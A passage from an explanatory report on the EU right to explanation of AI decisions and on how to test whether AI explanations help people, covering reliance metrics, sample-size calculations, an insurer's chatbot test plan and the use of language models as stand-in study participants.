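The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, contains a separate right. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The two rights differ in several ways:

| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Ones based on the output of most high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, with effects of that kind that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
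| Who must explain | Whoever controls the processing of the data, such as the credit agency in CK's case | The organisation that uses the system and takes the decision, such as a bank |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

Annex III of the EU AI Act covers systems for recruitment, for deciding who gets public benefits and, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes, for assessing people's creditworthiness. The right to an explanation in Article 86 matters most when an employee makes the final decision with a model's help, because such a decision may not count as solely automated. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A commentary from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc argues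 that its practical effect may be limited, partly for this reason.

The starting date of Article 86 is not entirely clear. Guidance from before the 2026 amendment, such as a consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025), gives 2 August 2026. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed the main rules on high-risk systems, which now apply to systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027. It did not delay the chapter that contains Article 86, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

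However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those delayed. For high-risk systems already on the market before the delayed date, Article 111(2) applies the Act to operators only if the design changes significantly from that date onwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

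These provisions suggest that an applicant whom a bank refuses in December 2026 probably can't rely on Article 86 yet. If the bank keeps the same model without significant changes, the applicant might not be able to rely on the article after December 2027 either. The recital that explains the delay doesn't mention Article 86, so a court could decide otherwise.

The GDPR right applies now but could still change. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) set out member states' position on simplifying data-protection rules, and White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations on amending the GDPR were still to come.

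### What the law requires and what people can use

The court's rejection of bare formulas fits the evidence. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, few people with machine-learning experience could accurately describe the scores on an explanation chart, so a scoring formula would be of little use to most applicants.

There is less evidence for relying on counterfactuals. In the blood-alcohol study described earlier, counterfactuals helped people only slightly. The fairness experiments measured people's opinions or their decisions about others. None of these studies followed refused applicants to see whether an explanation helped them correct a mistake or qualify later.

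An explanation can also meet the rules without giving the person anything to act on. The bank could tell the applicant that they would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment. That might satisfy the court, which asked for an explanation the applicant could understand, not one they could act on. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. Even then, neither right expressly entitles an applicant to error rates for different groups, so regulators and auditors would still have to look for discrimination.

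The bank could write a more useful letter without disclosing its whole model:

> Our scoring system gave you 88 points, and we lend at 100 or more. Nobody reviewed your score. The system used your income (£24,000), your debts (£9,000) and one missed payment in March, which cost you 12 points. If any of this is wrong, you can send us a bank statement and we will correct it and score you again. If there was a reason for the missed payment, or you think the decision is unfair, you can ask a lending officer to review it. The officer can approve the loan and will reply within 14 days. If the information is right, reducing your debts to £6,000 would bring you to 100 points. We will approve this loan if you do so within 12 months and nothing else gets worse.

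The order matters. An applicant who reads about the £3,000 first may start repaying it and never check whether they really missed a payment.

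## Testing whether the transparency works

Few researchers who propose a way of explaining AI check whether it explains anything to people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a large research database. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. The researchers read those 253 and found that 128 reported a study with people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

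The true share is almost certainly higher. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and it required a word such as "human" or "user" directly before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". It didn't include the terms "user study" or "participants". It would have missed *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), whose abstract describes two online experiments and a think-aloud study. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) used broader keywords and found 97 papers with human evaluations at just nine conferences over five years.

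Suh and colleagues also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, only one in five of which tested a method with users. That figure is probably a better guide to the better-known work. Many of the existing user tests are weak. Of the 128 studies, 13 didn't report how many people took part. Some had only two or three experts, and some just asked participants whether the explanation was explainable, yes or no.

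### Easy measures that mislead

Researchers who do involve people often take the shortcut of asking them to predict what the AI will say, or to rate how much they trust and like it. Buçinca and colleagues tested both shortcuts with photos of meals and a simulated AI that judged, with 75% accuracy, whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

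In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer after seeing the true fat content and the explanation. In the second, people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answer with both kinds of explanation, 19 saw only its answer, and 18 had no AI.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation most people trusted more | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
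| Explanation most people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Accuracy on the AI's errors, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy on the AI's errors, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

A team that ran only the prediction task would have concluded that the two explanations were equally informative. If it had instead asked people making real decisions which one they preferred, it would have chosen the list of ingredients, even though those people missed more of the AI's mistakes when they used it.

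Buçinca and colleagues think the results differ because people have to study the explanation to predict an AI's answer but can ignore it when making a decision. When they had 11 people make the decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Talking through each decision may have made participants pay more attention to the explanations, so a team that wants to see ordinary behaviour should let people work in silence and interview them afterwards.

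These experiments involved one task and two kinds of explanation, so they don't show that people usually prefer the worse design, though the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Other studies also find a gap between ratings and behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated language-model advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but neither kind of adviser changed how much people donated to charity. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who made more use of the underlying evidence said they relied on the AI less. A team that aimed for high ratings might therefore discourage the checking it wants users to do.

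### A plan for a test

Suppose the insurer wants to know whether its staff handle costly replies better when they see the relevant clause and its exclusions beside the chatbot's draft. It could plan the test in this order:

1. Write down the goal. Here, staff should correct more wrong drafts without rejecting many more right ones. If the goal were to help customers contest a refusal, the test would have to measure whether they found errors in their records.
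2. Use the real task and the people who do it. Claims staff could decide "covered" or "not covered" for past cases to which specialists know the answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI.
3. Compare the design with a bare prediction. A random half of the staff should see only the draft, and the rest should see the same draft with the clauses. A third group with no AI would show whether the chatbot helps at all.
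4. Include a realistic share of AI errors. The chatbot gets 90% of costly replies right, and staff who found that half its drafts were wrong would soon become unusually suspicious.
5. Record what people do. The main results are how often staff accept right drafts, how often they correct wrong ones and how long they take. Ratings can help to explain these results but can't replace them.
6. Agree what each kind of mistake costs before seeing any results, so that nobody can choose the costs that favour their own design.
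7. Keep measuring after release. Specialists could review a random sample of replies every month, including ones that staff accepted without changes, and repeat the test when the model changes. The insurer could also add a few drafts it knows to be wrong, provided the software stops any that staff approve.

The last step matters because experiments rarely last long enough to show what happens once a tool becomes routine. Raees and Papangelis found that most studies measure reliance one decision at a time and seldom examine how it develops over time.

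Step 5 separates the results for right and wrong drafts because an overall score can improve even if people get no better at telling right drafts from wrong ones, as seems to have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*.

### Switching and holding firm

When a person and an AI give the same answer, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or would have given that answer anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to answer before they see the AI's advice, and count only the cases where the two disagree. They use two measures:

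relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right answers that the person kept ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Relative self-reliance differs from error recovery, which counts every wrong AI answer, including those where the person was also wrong at first.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance barely changed, from 71.9% to 69.5%.

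The AI in this experiment was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers picked reviews so that it was right on half of them. People ended with about the same accuracy as the AI, 53.9% without highlighting and 56.3% with it. If they had changed or kept their answers at the same rates with the AI at its usual accuracy, they would have reached roughly 65% and 67%, about 20 points below the AI alone. This estimate assumes that people's own accuracy is the same whether the AI is right or wrong, and people would probably follow a better AI more often. The estimate still shows how a test with too many AI errors can hide serious underreliance.

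Asking for a first answer also changes what the team is testing, because it is a form of cognitive forcing. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review asked for one. If the insurer's staff will see the draft immediately in their daily work, at least one test group should too. The insurer can still measure that group's error recovery and the share of correct drafts it accepts.

### Which of two designs is better

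Suppose the insurer tests two designs, A and B, on 200 past cases. Staff working alone get 130 right (65%) and the chatbot gets 160 right (80%). They disagree on 90 cases, and the chatbot is right in 60 of those and the staff in the other 30.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the chatbot's right answer | 45 of 60 (75%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| Kept their own right answer | 12 of 30 (40%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
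| Correct decisions | 57 of 90 | 51 of 90 |

Users make more correct decisions with design A but catch more of the chatbot's errors with design B. The two percentages average 57.5% for both designs, so a simple average would not distinguish them.

Now suppose the chatbot is less accurate and gets 110 of the 200 cases right (55%). It might be right on 40 of the disagreements and wrong on 60. If staff behave as before, design A leads to 30 + 24 = 54 correct decisions and design B to 22 + 36 = 58. Staff using A make the correct decision 20 percentage points more often than staff using B when the chatbot is right, and 20 points less often when it is wrong. A is therefore better only if the chatbot is right in more of the disagreements than the staff are, which is the same as the chatbot being more accurate than the staff overall. A team that changes the model can't assume that the design that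 tested better before will still be better.

The costs of mistakes can also reverse the ranking. With the more accurate chatbot, staff using design A accept 18 wrong answers and reject 15 right ones, while staff using design B accept 12 and reject 27. B is better if accepting a wrong answer costs more than twice as much as rejecting a right one. For costly replies, the invented costs were £2,000 for accepting a wrong answer and £10 for rejecting a right one, so the mistakes would cost £36,150 with A and £24,270 with B. The £10 is based on a specialist resolving the case whenever staff disagree with the chatbot. If staff had the final say, rejecting a right answer could cost far more.

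The similar photos in the bird experiment by Casolin and colleagues involved the same trade-off, but the estimates were imprecise. Compared with highlighting, the photos raised relative AI reliance by between 0.3 and 32.9 percentage points, so the effect could be negligible or very large.

### How many people to test

Suppose staff now correct 30% of wrong drafts and the insurer hopes that the new design will raise this to 45%. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be these two rates and *p* their average, 0.375. The number of responses to wrong drafts that each group must provide is:

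*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, at 80%. With these rates, *n* is about 163. Halving the improvement to be detected would roughly quadruple *n*.

The formula assumes independent responses, as when 163 people each judge one wrong draft. Several responses from one person provide less information than the same number from different people, because a careful person tends to be careful every time. If each person judges *m* wrong drafts and the correlation between responses from the same person is *ρ*, the team needs to multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*.

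If each employee reviews 20 drafts and the chatbot is right on 90% of them, two will be wrong. With a correlation of 0.2, each group needs 163 × 1.2, or about 196, responses to wrong drafts, which would take 98 people. With four wrong drafts per person, each group would need 261 responses but only 66 people. An insurer with few staff may have to use this higher error rate. It could then weight the results by the chatbot's real accuracy and check them against the monthly reviews, since staff may behave differently when errors are more common.

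Many experiments on explanations were too small to detect moderate improvements. In Cohen and colleagues' study, each group gave 80 responses to wrong answers. Even if those responses had been independent, a rate of 30% would have had to rise to about 52% for the test to detect the change reliably. A non-significant result from a test this small is therefore weak evidence that an explanation doesn't work.

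Treating repeated responses as independent creates the opposite problem, making a difference look more certain than it is. Buçinca and colleagues report that people who saw explanations with the AI's answers made 74% of decisions correctly, compared with 68% for people who saw only the answers (*p* = .02). For that test, the researchers counted about 2,000 answers as separate observations, although they came from 84 people, only 19 of whom were in the group without explanations. They analysed the comparison between the two kinds of explanation by person, so it doesn't have this flaw.

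### Relying too much or on the wrong cases

In the example with the better chatbot, design A produced more correct decisions than design B, but staff would have made even more (60 out of 90) if they had always followed the chatbot. To improve the design, the insurer needs to know whether staff follow the chatbot too rarely or in the wrong cases.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two problems by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker. They use four scores:

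- The baseline is the better result of always following the AI or always following the person's first answer.
- The best score is what the ideal decision-maker would get by choosing between the two answers in each case.
- The matched score is the most that the ideal decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the real people did.
- The actual score is what those people got.

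The losses are then:

reliance loss = (best − matched) ÷ (best − baseline)

discrimination loss = (matched − actual) ÷ (best − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. Discrimination loss comes from failing to tell the cases where the AI is right from those where it is wrong. In the insurer's example, the baseline is 60 and the best score is 90, if we assume that a perfect decision-maker could always tell who was right:

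| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Times staff followed the chatbot | 63 | 45 |
| Matched score | 87 | 75 |
| Actual score | 57 | 51 |
| Reliance loss | 10% | 50% |
| Discrimination loss | 100% | 80% |

With design A, staff follow the chatbot 63 times, close to the ideal 60, so telling them to trust it more or trust it less would achieve little. Their problem is choosing when to follow it. Staff using design B have the same problem, but they also follow the chatbot too rarely, so telling them how accurate it is might help.

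Staff using A follow 75% of the chatbot's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, while staff using B follow 55% and 40%. The gap is 15 points in both cases, so the designs mainly differ in how willing they make people to follow the chatbot. B's lower discrimination loss doesn't mean that its staff are better at spotting errors.

Guo and colleagues used their method to reanalyse earlier experiments. On Bansal and colleagues' law-school questions, people had followed the AI somewhat too often, but this caused little loss. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people recognise when the AI is likely to be right. Describing how the AI reached its answer may not do this.

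In an experiment with fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from people's answers, so no explanation could have produced much complementary performance. A team can check for this in a pilot by comparing the best possible score with the baseline before paying for a larger test.

The best score is hard to estimate, however. The estimate in the insurer's example assumes that the right answer is always known, but a policy might be too ambiguous for anyone to know. Guo and colleagues treat this kind of estimate as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they group similar cases and work out the best choice for each group. If the two limits are far apart, the team can't tell how much of the loss a better design could recover.

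The method also requires both people's own answers and their final decisions. But it is more informative than a single ratio such as Palod and colleagues' false-trust score, which can fall even when people accept more wrong answers.

### AI models as stand-in participants

Because tests with people are slow and expensive, some researchers have asked whether language models could replace the participants. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) used seven models in place of the participants in a study of counterfactual and causal explanations. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, though some matched people better than others.

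In November 2026, Kenny and colleagues extended the idea to 14 models and adapted versions of five studies. They expected the models only to rank the explanations in the same order as people did, not to reproduce people's exact scores. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order. The average was 0.65, and individual models ranged from 0.31 to 0.88.

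| What the study measured | Average correlation | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in a film after an explained recommendation | 0.76 | All 14 models had positive correlations |
| Learning from explanations | 0.71 | Eight models matched the human order exactly |
| Accuracy at predicting incomes | 0.67 | Four models matched it exactly |
| Improving a diabetes model | 0.57 | Two models had negative correlations |
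| Willingness to follow advice after a refused loan | 0.51 | All 14 were less willing to make larger changes |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The studies of learning, incomes and the diabetes model each compared only three conditions, so a random order would have a positive correlation half the time, and swapping two adjacent conditions in the correct order would still give 0.5. The film and loan studies compared what people and models said they would do, so they provide no evidence about behaviour.

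On a second reliance task, identifying people's professions from biographies, the models did so well alone that the AI's advice could do little to help. Kenny and colleagues left that task out of their main results. In the diabetes study, only five models had correlations clearly above zero. Of the 420 responses the researchers examined, 21% contradicted the numbers or rules the model had received.

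Models also agreed with people more often when the differences between explanations were large. This limits the models' usefulness, because a team most needs a test when it can't easily guess which of two similar designs is better.

The income study also left out the comparison that matters most to a designer, between AI advice alone and AI advice with an explanation. Its responses came either with no advice or with both advice and an explanation, so the study can't show whether models would correctly predict what an explanation adds to the advice.

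Running a model more times makes its ranking more stable but doesn't solve these problems, because a stable ranking can still differ from people's. Kenny and colleagues found that about 100 responses recovered 93.4% of the comparisons that a model made with the full data.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gives more reasons for caution, citing evidence that language models vary less than people and exaggerate majority opinions, and that small changes to a prompt can alter their answers. Kenny and colleagues, however, tested one model and found that its most common answer stayed the same across different wordings for 148 of 150 combinations of question and explanation. In the donation study, a model gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times researchers asked it directly. When it advised real people in conversation, it suggested £36.70 on average, close to the human advisers' £35.90. A model's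 answer to a single question may therefore be a poor guide even to its own behaviour in a conversation.

Another, simpler reason to doubt that models can stand in for people in tests of overreliance is that a model always receives the whole explanation as input. It could rate a long list of exclusions as helpful when most busy employees would never read to the end.

Kenny and colleagues present their method as an addition to user testing rather than a replacement. The insurer could use several models to compare ten draft layouts, look for confusing wording and choose three or four to try with staff. These should include at least one layout that the models ranked low, because otherwise the insurer couldn't tell whether they had rejected a good one.
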